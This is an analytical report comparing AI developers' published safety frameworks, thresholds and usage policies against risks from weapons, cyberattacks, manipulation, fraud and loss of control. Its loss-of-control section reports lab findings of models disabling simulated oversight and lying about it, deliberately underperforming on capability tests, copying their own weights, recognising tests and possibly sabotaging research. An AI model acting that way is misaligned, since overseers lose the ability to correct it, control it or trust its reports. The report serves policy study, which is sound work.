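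### The frameworks in force in late 2026

The Report's table describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic (2026) lists a complete rewrite, version 3.0, that took effect on 24 February 2026. It also lists three updates by the end of May, and version 3.4 followed on 8 July. Some of the updates only clarified wording or changed who reviews the company's work, but version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

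Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, has thresholds for four abilities or situations:

- a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon;
- a model can replace the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop novel ones;
- people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely;
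- AI can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself, though for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research.

These thresholds no longer include radiological and nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks, which Anthropic listed as under assessment in version 2.2, have no threshold either.

OpenAI's position is harder to establish. The Report's table describes version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, the company announced that it was revising this document. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) connects the rewrite to Astra, a model nearing the "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document dates from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's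 *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the plan more mildly, as an effort to "evolve" the framework.

OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* classified the model as Critical under it and linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that on 18 November the company published safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. These include training models without an internet connection and being able to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It is unclear whether these safeguards are part of the rewrite, so version 2 remains the latest confirmed version.

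OpenAI (2026) had meanwhile published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its headings use "systemic risk" in the EU sense, but none of these four risks is systemic in the Report's sense. OpenAI still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

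For other companies, the best recent evidence is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy non-profit. Seven experts graded nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The *Index* reports that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks. It credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation and misalignment, but both were already in version 3.0, so the praise may partly refer to that version. It also mentions loss-of-control provisions at Meta, but the Report's table lists none for that company.

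The table below gives the latest confirmed version for each of eight major developers. For six of them, that is the version METR listed in December 2025, so readers should check the company's site before citing it as current policy.

| Developer | Framework and date | Risks listed | Change since the Report's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Misalignment added; cyber, radiological and nuclear entries gone |
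| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Same version; rewrite announced in August 2026 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control | New document |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, as of December 2025 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | Update reported by June 2026 |
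| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, as of December 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | Update reported by June 2026; may now include loss of control |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, as of December 2025 | CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Update reported by June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, as of December 2025 | CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomy, including AI research | No later version confirmed |
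| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, as of December 2025 | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research | No later version confirmed |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, as of December 2025 | Cyber; CBRN; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale | No later version confirmed |

The confirmed changes at Anthropic and OpenAI alter some of the counts in the Report's table. If the other frameworks have stayed the same, four companies now list manipulation instead of three, and eight list loss of control (defined to include misalignment, autonomy and self-replication) instead of six.

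The number of companies covering cyberattacks would drop from eleven to ten if the Responsible Scaling Policy were Anthropic's only framework. But Anthropic says it handles legal requirements such as California's in separate compliance frameworks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, who calls the company's "frontier compliance framework" a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. That framework could still contain a threshold for cyberattacks, so a reader should check it before concluding that Anthropic has none. A fair comparison counts every framework a company has and records which one supports each finding.

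### Developers without a framework

None of the twelve companies on METR's December 2025 list is Chinese. The Future of Life Institute found that Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu.ai) had no published framework by June 2026. It also urged the French developer Mistral to publish one. Z.ai and Mistral had both promised at Seoul to do so. The institute's index covers only nine companies, so it does not show whether other Chinese developers had published frameworks.

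These companies still take some precautions. The index notes that Alibaba Cloud divides safety work between its model team and a security team, and discloses more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misalignment. Z.ai has some infrastructure for responding to incidents. The reviewers thought that the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflected Chinese regulation. Binding rules may protect the public as effectively as a voluntary policy, but they don't show what a company has itself promised.

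### What most frameworks contain

METR compared the twelve frameworks by looking for nine common elements. The table shows how many had each one in December 2025.

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
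| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Drawing out full capabilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Process for updates | 12 | None |

Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had all nine elements, while Cohere had the fewest, with four. METR's table is useful for judging a framework as a whole, but it does not show whether an element applies to each risk. METR would count a company as having capability thresholds even if it had a detailed threshold for biological weapons and none for manipulation.

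The rows on halting may already be out of date. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

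Under version 3.4, Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model as needed when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also says it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but does not promise to.

### Other company documents and their force

A usage policy sets rules for customers. The latest revision of Anthropic's policy requires high-risk health, legal and financial uses to involve a person with the authority to review and change Claude's recommendations, as the Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* reports. Such rules can reduce harm from bad medical advice, a risk that frameworks rarely mention. They apply however capable the model is. If a customer breaks them, the company has grounds to act against the customer but no obligation to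 test or withhold the model. Enforcement can also be limited. The same revision, in force from 12 November 2026, bans sustained cruelty towards Anthropic's models, but Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* reports that the ban is enforced mainly through Claude's ability to end the conversation.

Some companies also publish a specification of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Under the new text, models should help users make their own decisions, which is close to the Report's concern with human autonomy. But a specification is an aim for training, and OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the text.

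System cards provide evidence about individual models. They can show whether a company tests for a risk that its framework omits, but testing one model does not commit the company to running the same test on the next. They can also show how confidently a company has ruled out that a model has reached a threshold. In the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic noted that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had reached the threshold for AI research.

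Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) analyses misalignment in high-stakes settings at length and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. These reports commit Anthropic to more than a system card does, because the company promises to keep its practices in line with the safeguards they describe or to report noteworthy changes.

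Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains goals with target dates. In February 2026 the company set out to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) in its protections against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to match the combined results of everyone in Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October, ahead of its January 2027 target. Anthropic says roadmap goals are not "hard commitments". They also differ from if-then commitments because they are due by a calendar date rather than when a model reaches a certain ability.

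Under the Hiroshima Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI, companies answer the same questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. The common questions make practices easier to compare, but a company can describe its practices without saying which test result would make it change them. The Future of Life Institute counts participation as information sharing, which it grades separately from safety frameworks.

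Sustainability reports give figures for a company's energy use, water use and emissions, sometimes with targets. Economic reports describe how people use AI at work or how it might affect jobs. Both kinds of report concern effects that accumulate across many models and users, so they are unlikely to contain a condition for delaying a particular release. They are still the most likely place to find information on the Report's systemic risks. The AI Safety Index can't replace them because none of its 37 indicators is about jobs or the environment.

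### The four verdicts

For each named risk, a reader can reach one of four verdicts:

- Covered: the framework gives the risk a threshold or criterion and a response tied to it.
- Named only: the framework mentions the risk but ties no threshold or response to it.
- Covered in another document: the framework is silent, but another policy or report of the same company deals with the risk.
- Absent: no company document examined deals with the risk.

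OpenAI clearly covers cyberattacks. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached this threshold and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

The company itself must promise the response. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. For novel chemical and biological weapons, the recommendations would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale from RAND, a research organisation. Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its present ones to more uses, and to share policy recommendations with governments. The risk is covered either way, but quoting the industry column would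 credit Anthropic with a promise that it says it cannot make alone.

Expert readers sometimes disagree about whether a framework contains a response to a risk. METR found conditions for halting deployment in xAI's framework, while the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breach of xAI's thresholds to its deployment decisions. They may have read different versions, or the institute may have wanted a more explicit link. On the institute's reading, the risks in xAI's framework would count only as named. Quoting the relevant passage beside the verdict lets others check which reading is right.

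"Covered in another document" also needs a note, because the document could be anything from a ban that the company enforces to a page of statistics. If a framework names a risk without a threshold and a usage policy deals with it in detail, the verdict is "named only", but a note should mention the policy. "Absent" should come with a list of the documents examined, since one more document could overturn it. Companies without a framework can only receive "covered in another document" or "absent".

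### An example: Cohere

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, lists four main risks in its framework, according to METR. Child sexual exploitation and malware are classed as malicious use, while insecure code and illegal discriminatory outcomes are classed as harmful outputs that can arise in ordinary use.

| Risk in Cohere's framework | Nearest named risk | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
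| Child sexual exploitation | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Covered in part |
| Malware | Cyberattacks | Covered in part |
| Insecure code | Reliability challenges | Covered in part |
| Illegal discriminatory outcomes | Bias (2025 list only) | Covered |

Cohere's framework has no capability thresholds, but its likelihood and severity ratings are criteria with a response attached, so they meet the definition of "covered". This approach also suits risks that arise in ordinary use. A model can write insecure code without reaching a new level of ability, and the risk that it discriminates illegally may depend on whether a customer uses it to summarise meetings or to screen job applicants.

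Three of the verdicts are partial because the Report's sections are broader than Cohere's entries, so the other harms in each section, such as scams, need to be checked separately. The verdicts also give little indication of how strong Cohere's response is. METR found deployment safeguards and model-weight security at Cohere, but no conditions for halting development or deployment.

Biological weapons, which are not among the four risks, illustrate the other verdicts. If Cohere discusses them in the framework without a criterion or response, they count as named only. If the framework does not mention them but the company's usage policy prohibits customers from seeking help with such weapons, they count as covered in another document. They count as absent only if none of the company documents examined addresses them.

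### Common errors

A common error is to use a superseded version of a framework. Someone who relied on the Report's table in late 2026 would still credit Anthropic with thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons, and would miss the new one for misalignment. A company's own list of versions can also be out of date. Anthropic's list from 26 May 2026 ended at version 3.3, and version 3.4 took effect six weeks later. Each verdict should therefore give the version number and the date the reader checked it.

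It is a mistake to read a company's mention of a risk as a commitment. METR lists two risks for G42, biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, while the Report's table adds advanced manipulation and autonomous operation. The Report may have included subjects that G42 raises without setting thresholds for them. Magic's policy needs similar care, because the company calls its capability levels "illustrative" and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models.

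Readers also overlook risks that a company addresses outside its framework. Anthropic says in its policy that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI regularly reports on how it disrupts malicious uses of its systems, so those reports are worth checking before marking scams as absent. To reach the verdict "covered in another document", a reader has to be able to name the document, and can't just assume that a large company must have dealt with the risk somewhere.

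## Malicious use: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and criminal content

The frameworks' coverage varies across the four malicious uses that the 2026 edition names. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose thresholds are among the most detailed, all cover biological and chemical weapons but differ on cyberattacks and manipulation. None of them sets a threshold for scams or fake sexual images, although these harms already have many documented victims.

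### Biological and chemical weapons

Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI can already supply much of the advice a weapon-maker would need. It can explain how to obtain pathogens and toxins, simplify technical procedures and help when an experiment fails. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Such troubleshooting relies on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people usually acquire only by working in a laboratory.

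A high score on such a test does not show that a novice could build a weapon. Early uplift trials found small effects or none, mostly not statistically significant, but they had few participants and used models that were soon surpassed. A more recent trial found that an AI system without safeguards gave substantial help, compared with internet access alone, on tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. Researchers often use harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because the real work could break national security laws or weapons treaties. An attacker would still need to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

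Anthropic and OpenAI each set a lower threshold for help to people with little training and a higher one that mainly concerns new weapons.

| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | The model substitutes for scarce specialists, so that a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a novel weapon |
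| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "High": the model gives novices meaningful help to create known biological or chemical threats | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a regulated or novel biological threat from start to finish without a person |

The lower thresholds are similar. OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline is important because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might find a small increase each time and never notice the total increase.

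The higher thresholds differ more. Anthropic's requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists, who number in the hundreds, for a team that might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. It applies only to novel weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. OpenAI's does not require the model to replace anyone. If a model helped a good virologist to design a dangerous new pathogen, OpenAI would probably have to call it Critical, while Anthropic might not consider its own threshold met. OpenAI would also call a model Critical if it ran laboratory equipment and made a known, regulated pathogen unaided, which Anthropic's higher threshold does not cover.

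Anthropic changed the wording of its higher threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, the old text was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and Anthropic calls the revision a clarification. But the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model that greatly speeds up such a team would arguably have met the old one but now must do the work of a missing specialist.

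Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches a critical capability level, the company's term for a threshold, if its help would let actors with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that the company has since added tracked levels below the critical ones for CBRN weapons and misalignment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the company's newest frontier model separately against the critical and tracked levels for CBRN weapons.

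The companies also respond differently. At the lower threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content), exemptions for trusted users, and continual attempts to break the safeguards. GovAI notes that Anthropic commits to these protections whatever its competitors do. At the higher threshold, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong to more uses. OpenAI makes a stronger written commitment to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

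OpenAI's promise has an exception for what it calls marginal risk. If the company rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements. It must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

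The lower thresholds have already affected releases. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3, and OpenAI first activated its High safeguards for GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first model to trigger Google DeepMind's early warning for chemical and biological risk. In September 2026 Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's first chemical and biological threshold but not its second. The model therefore needs the ASL-3 protections, but the commitment to extend them to more uses does not yet apply.

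All three companies cover this risk, though their scope differs from the Report's. Chemical weapons get less attention than the thresholds suggest. OpenAI builds safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons but uses its biological tests as the indicator for the whole category, because biological threats are potentially more severe. A model with unusual skill in chemistry could therefore cross the threshold without any test detecting it.

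The Report's section also covers specialised biological tools, which predict or design proteins and other molecules. It cites a study that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. A company's framework applies to its own models, so it has little effect on tools that university groups release. The framework can still matter when a chatbot it covers operates such a tool for someone who could not use it alone.

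Frameworks often include radiological and nuclear weapons, which have no section in the Report. In April 2025, OpenAI moved them from its tracked categories to its research categories, which cover dangers it studies without setting thresholds. It explained that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, the materials are hard to obtain, and nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI's models should still refuse high-risk requests about building such weapons.

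### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks comes from both competitions and real intrusions. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. Another system placed in the top 3% of a contest at high school level but solved no challenges in a professional one. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, while people made only the critical decisions.

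Bengio and colleagues find strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI in their operations. They cannot tell whether AI has increased the number or severity of attacks, partly because a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection. When they wrote, nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. About five months after publication, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

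OpenAI's High threshold applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. For models at this threshold, OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company.

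A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws at scale without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the April 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It raises the concern that AI could massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. The November 2025 intrusion supports this concern, since people still made the key decisions and it is debatable whether the operation was automated in OpenAI's sense. OpenAI announced that a model had reached the Critical threshold less than seventeen months after publishing the framework, so that threshold was closer than it sounded.

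OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and on 1 September it designated the model Critical.

OpenAI based the designation on benchmarks and expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits from known vulnerabilities. The model might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During this test, Astra found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. In the expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also found a way to gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user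 account.

Because of the designation, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and launch, and initially limited its advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It planned to expand access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Attackers can keep trying, so OpenAI adds classifiers, monitoring and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

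It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models. The rule was to halt further development until the company had specified a Critical standard of safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI described Astra's safeguards in some detail and judged them sufficient, but did not set out a Critical standard for comparison.

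OpenAI paused certain frontier training runs for two weeks and held back some larger ones until 28 August. But it linked the pause to the Hugging Face incident and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, so the threshold's effect is hard to separate from the incident's. OpenAI went ahead with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describing it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

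Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also has a cyber threshold, for models that help enough with high-impact attacks to add to harm on a severe scale. Google initially restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon. According to the Slovenian news report *Prepameten model umetne inteligence*, which draws on the news agency AFP, Google volunteered to give the American government access first and planned to collect testers' feedback before a wider release.

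The Slovenian report adds that Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of trusted organisations. Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company can restrict a model without one. However, outsiders cannot know in advance what would make it do so again.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind therefore cover cyberattacks. Anthropic is rated "covered in another document" because its Usage Policy bans malicious hacking. A threshold in its separate compliance framework would change this rating to "covered".

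OpenAI's cyber thresholds cover only the most serious part of the Report's subject. The Report describes underground markets that sell ready-made AI hacking tools to people with little skill. Such a buyer could use a model far below the High threshold to do considerable damage to a small business. The Report also covers attacks on AI systems themselves, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates a system through malicious input. The thresholds measure what a model can do to other systems and do not test for this weakness.

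### Influence and manipulation

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how much they agree with a statement before and after reading a text or talking to a chatbot. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, from four of the experiments that Bengio and colleagues summarise.

| Subject and format | Participants | Effect of AI | Effect of human writers or speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
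| Political propaganda, written text | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Policy issues, written text | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| Policy issues, conversation | 76,977 | 12 | Not measured |
| Trivia answers, conversation | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |

In these experiments AI roughly matched people in writing and did better in conversation about trivia. The largest study, by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025, also found that persuasiveness rose by about 1.8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model.

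Evidence from outside the laboratory was much weaker when the 2026 edition came out. AI companies that investigated influence operations on their services found little sign that people had widely shared the content. Only about 1% of social media content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated. Bengio and colleagues suggest that distribution may be the main obstacle, because getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. People may also resist changing their minds when being wrong would have consequences for them.

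Bengio and colleagues cite a study which estimated that consumer complaints written by AI were 9 percentage points more likely to secure compensation than those written by people. This is stronger evidence of persuasion than a change in questionnaire answers, because the complaints led to real compensation. It does not show that a political campaign could use AI to sway millions of unwilling voters.

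The Beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a risk category, graded from low to critical alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025, arguing that many of the problems it poses need solutions at the level of systems or society, and that it does not meet the company's definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

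OpenAI now handles persuasion through other rules. Its Model Spec prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and its policies ban using them for political campaigning or lobbying. It also investigates influence operations. It sits on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops standards for recording where content came from, and supports state laws on the subject.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale. The company said the addition put into practice its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people.

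The companies mainly disagree about severity. OpenAI did not claim that its models were weak persuaders, so the persuasion experiments do not contradict its reasons for no longer tracking persuasion. But the experiments show that researchers can test persuasive ability against a human standard, and that AI systems often match or exceed non-experts. This strengthens the case for at least measuring persuasion before each release, as OpenAI would have to do if it still tracked the category. Google DeepMind's approach is still difficult to apply because its staff must judge when a change in beliefs would lead to severe harm, which persuasion experiments do not measure.

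Google DeepMind's framework covers manipulation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions persuasion only to explain why OpenAI removed it, but the company's newer Frontier Governance Framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation. Those tiers cover the risk if OpenAI ties a response to them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no such threshold, so the relevant document is its Usage Policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy does discuss models that deceive or manipulate users, but as a danger from misaligned AI, not as misuse by propagandists.

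Besides deliberate propaganda, the Report's section covers chatbots that flatter their users and companion apps whose design for engagement can foster dependence or reinforce harmful beliefs. In these cases there may be no malicious user for a company to ban. Training models to be less manipulative is also difficult, because researchers disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends. Telling people that content is AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and people who know a lot about AI are as likely to be deceived as others.

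### AI-generated content and criminal activity

Criminals already use AI to clone voices, make fake videos and blackmail people with invented images. Bengio and colleagues describe cases in which executives authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. One study estimated that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. Most "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, explicitly target women.

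The fakes are also becoming harder to recognise. After a five-minute conversation, participants in one study mistook text from GPT-4o for human writing 77% of the time. In another study, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Reported incidents are rising, but nobody knows how common these crimes are because victims often don't report them, out of embarrassment or fear of further harm.

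Apart from Cohere's partial coverage, the frameworks set no thresholds for these harms. A capability threshold would be an odd choice because widely available tools can already produce convincing voices and images, so the threshold would have been reached before the company wrote the policy. It might be more useful to measure how often a model produces forbidden images despite its filters, or how quickly the company closes fraudsters' accounts.

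Companies instead rely on measures that apply to every model. The usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google prohibit fraud and the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI and Google also explicitly ban intimate imagery made without the subject's consent. OpenAI says its wider safety measures address many harms that are not severe enough to fall under its framework. Google's protections for Gemini 4 Argon include monitoring after launch, action against accounts and safeguards that operate while the model is answering.

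Before training, a developer can filter sexual content out of the data, which Bengio and colleagues consider an effective way to make intimate images harder to produce. After training, classifiers can block requests or outputs. Users sometimes get around these filters or move to a system that has none. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the original developer can't cut off their access by closing an account.

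Labels and detection tools are only partly effective against deepfakes. In one study, warning labels raised people's accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. Researchers found that detection tools performed about 50% worse on deepfakes in circulation than on the benchmarks developers usually use. Watermarks can mark a file as AI-generated, but skilled users can remove them. For some material, such as sexual images of children, identifying the file as fake does not undo the harm.

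OpenAI publishes reports on the scams, influence operations and other abuses it has found and disrupted. These reports are useful because they describe real rather than hypothetical offenders and can show how criminals adapt. But they include only the cases the company detected and chose to publish, so a fall in the number of reported cases could mean less crime, better concealment or a smaller investigations team.

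The verdict for all three companies is "covered in another document". Their usage policies name most of the harms in the Report's section. But the commitment is weaker than the one for biological weapons, because the bans on fraud and fake intimate images do not specify a failure rate at which the company would have to hold back a model.

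## Malfunctions: loss of control and reliability failures

The Report's second category, malfunctions, covers harm that nobody intends. The 2026 edition lists two such risks, loss of control and unreliability. Many companies' frameworks have thresholds for abilities that could contribute to a loss of control, although few name the scenario itself. Almost none has a threshold for unreliable output, such as invented facts or faulty code.

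### What a loss of control would require

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, the systems must have abilities that could undermine human control, have a propensity to use those abilities harmfully, and be deployed where they have the access and opportunity to cause harm.

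Experts disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough for a model to cause a loss of control. The candidates include pursuing long-term goals despite obstacles, deceiving or persuading people, evading monitoring, and copying itself to other machines. Another is situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it.

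A harmful propensity could come from a person who instructs a system to escape control. The more common worry is misalignment, which can arise by accident in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

The third condition depends on which systems people choose to deploy the AI in, what resources they let it reach, and what they let it do without approval. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to cause lasting harm, while an agent with access to cloud computing could in principle set up new machines for itself.

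In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. In laboratory tests, models told to pursue a goal at all costs disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models scored lower on ability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server the weights that researchers had presented as its own.

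Agents still lost track of long tasks, and models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computing power. A loss of control would require a system to combine many such abilities over a long period in the real world, which Bengio and colleagues considered beyond the systems of the time.

Their judgement rests on evidence published before December 2025, and these abilities were improving quickly. The length of task that agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Expert opinion ranges from considering the eventual danger implausible to considering human extinction a plausible outcome.

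There was also too little evidence to show when a model becomes likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be mandatory. Companies face the same difficulty when they write frameworks, and most use proxies, which are testable abilities or situations that could contribute to a loss of control. Between two and nine of the twelve frameworks in the Report's table address the risk, depending on which proxies a reader accepts.

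### Automated AI research

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes AI Self-improvement among its tracked categories. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research.

OpenAI gives two signs of the Critical level. The early sign is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is a model that lets the company make an advance as large as the step from its o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and keep up that pace for several months.

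At High, the only required response is stronger security. At Critical, OpenAI would halt further development, as it would for weapons and cyberattacks.

The framework connects this category with human control. OpenAI worries that research could speed up until its oversight was no longer enough to identify new risks, including risks to its control of the AI system. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI repeated this worry in a later post, saying that people may struggle to monitor or direct research that AI increasingly carries out, and could lose practical control over how AI develops. The company added that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". For OpenAI at least, it is therefore reasonable to count automated research as a proxy for loss of control.

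This proxy would detect one route to the Report's loss-of-control scenario, where AI gains dangerous abilities faster than its developers can study them. People could lose control gradually this way even if no model deceived anyone. The proxy would miss a model that was a mediocre researcher but a skilled hacker. It also does not measure propensity, so a model that did excellent research under close supervision would reach the same threshold as one that quietly sabotaged its research.

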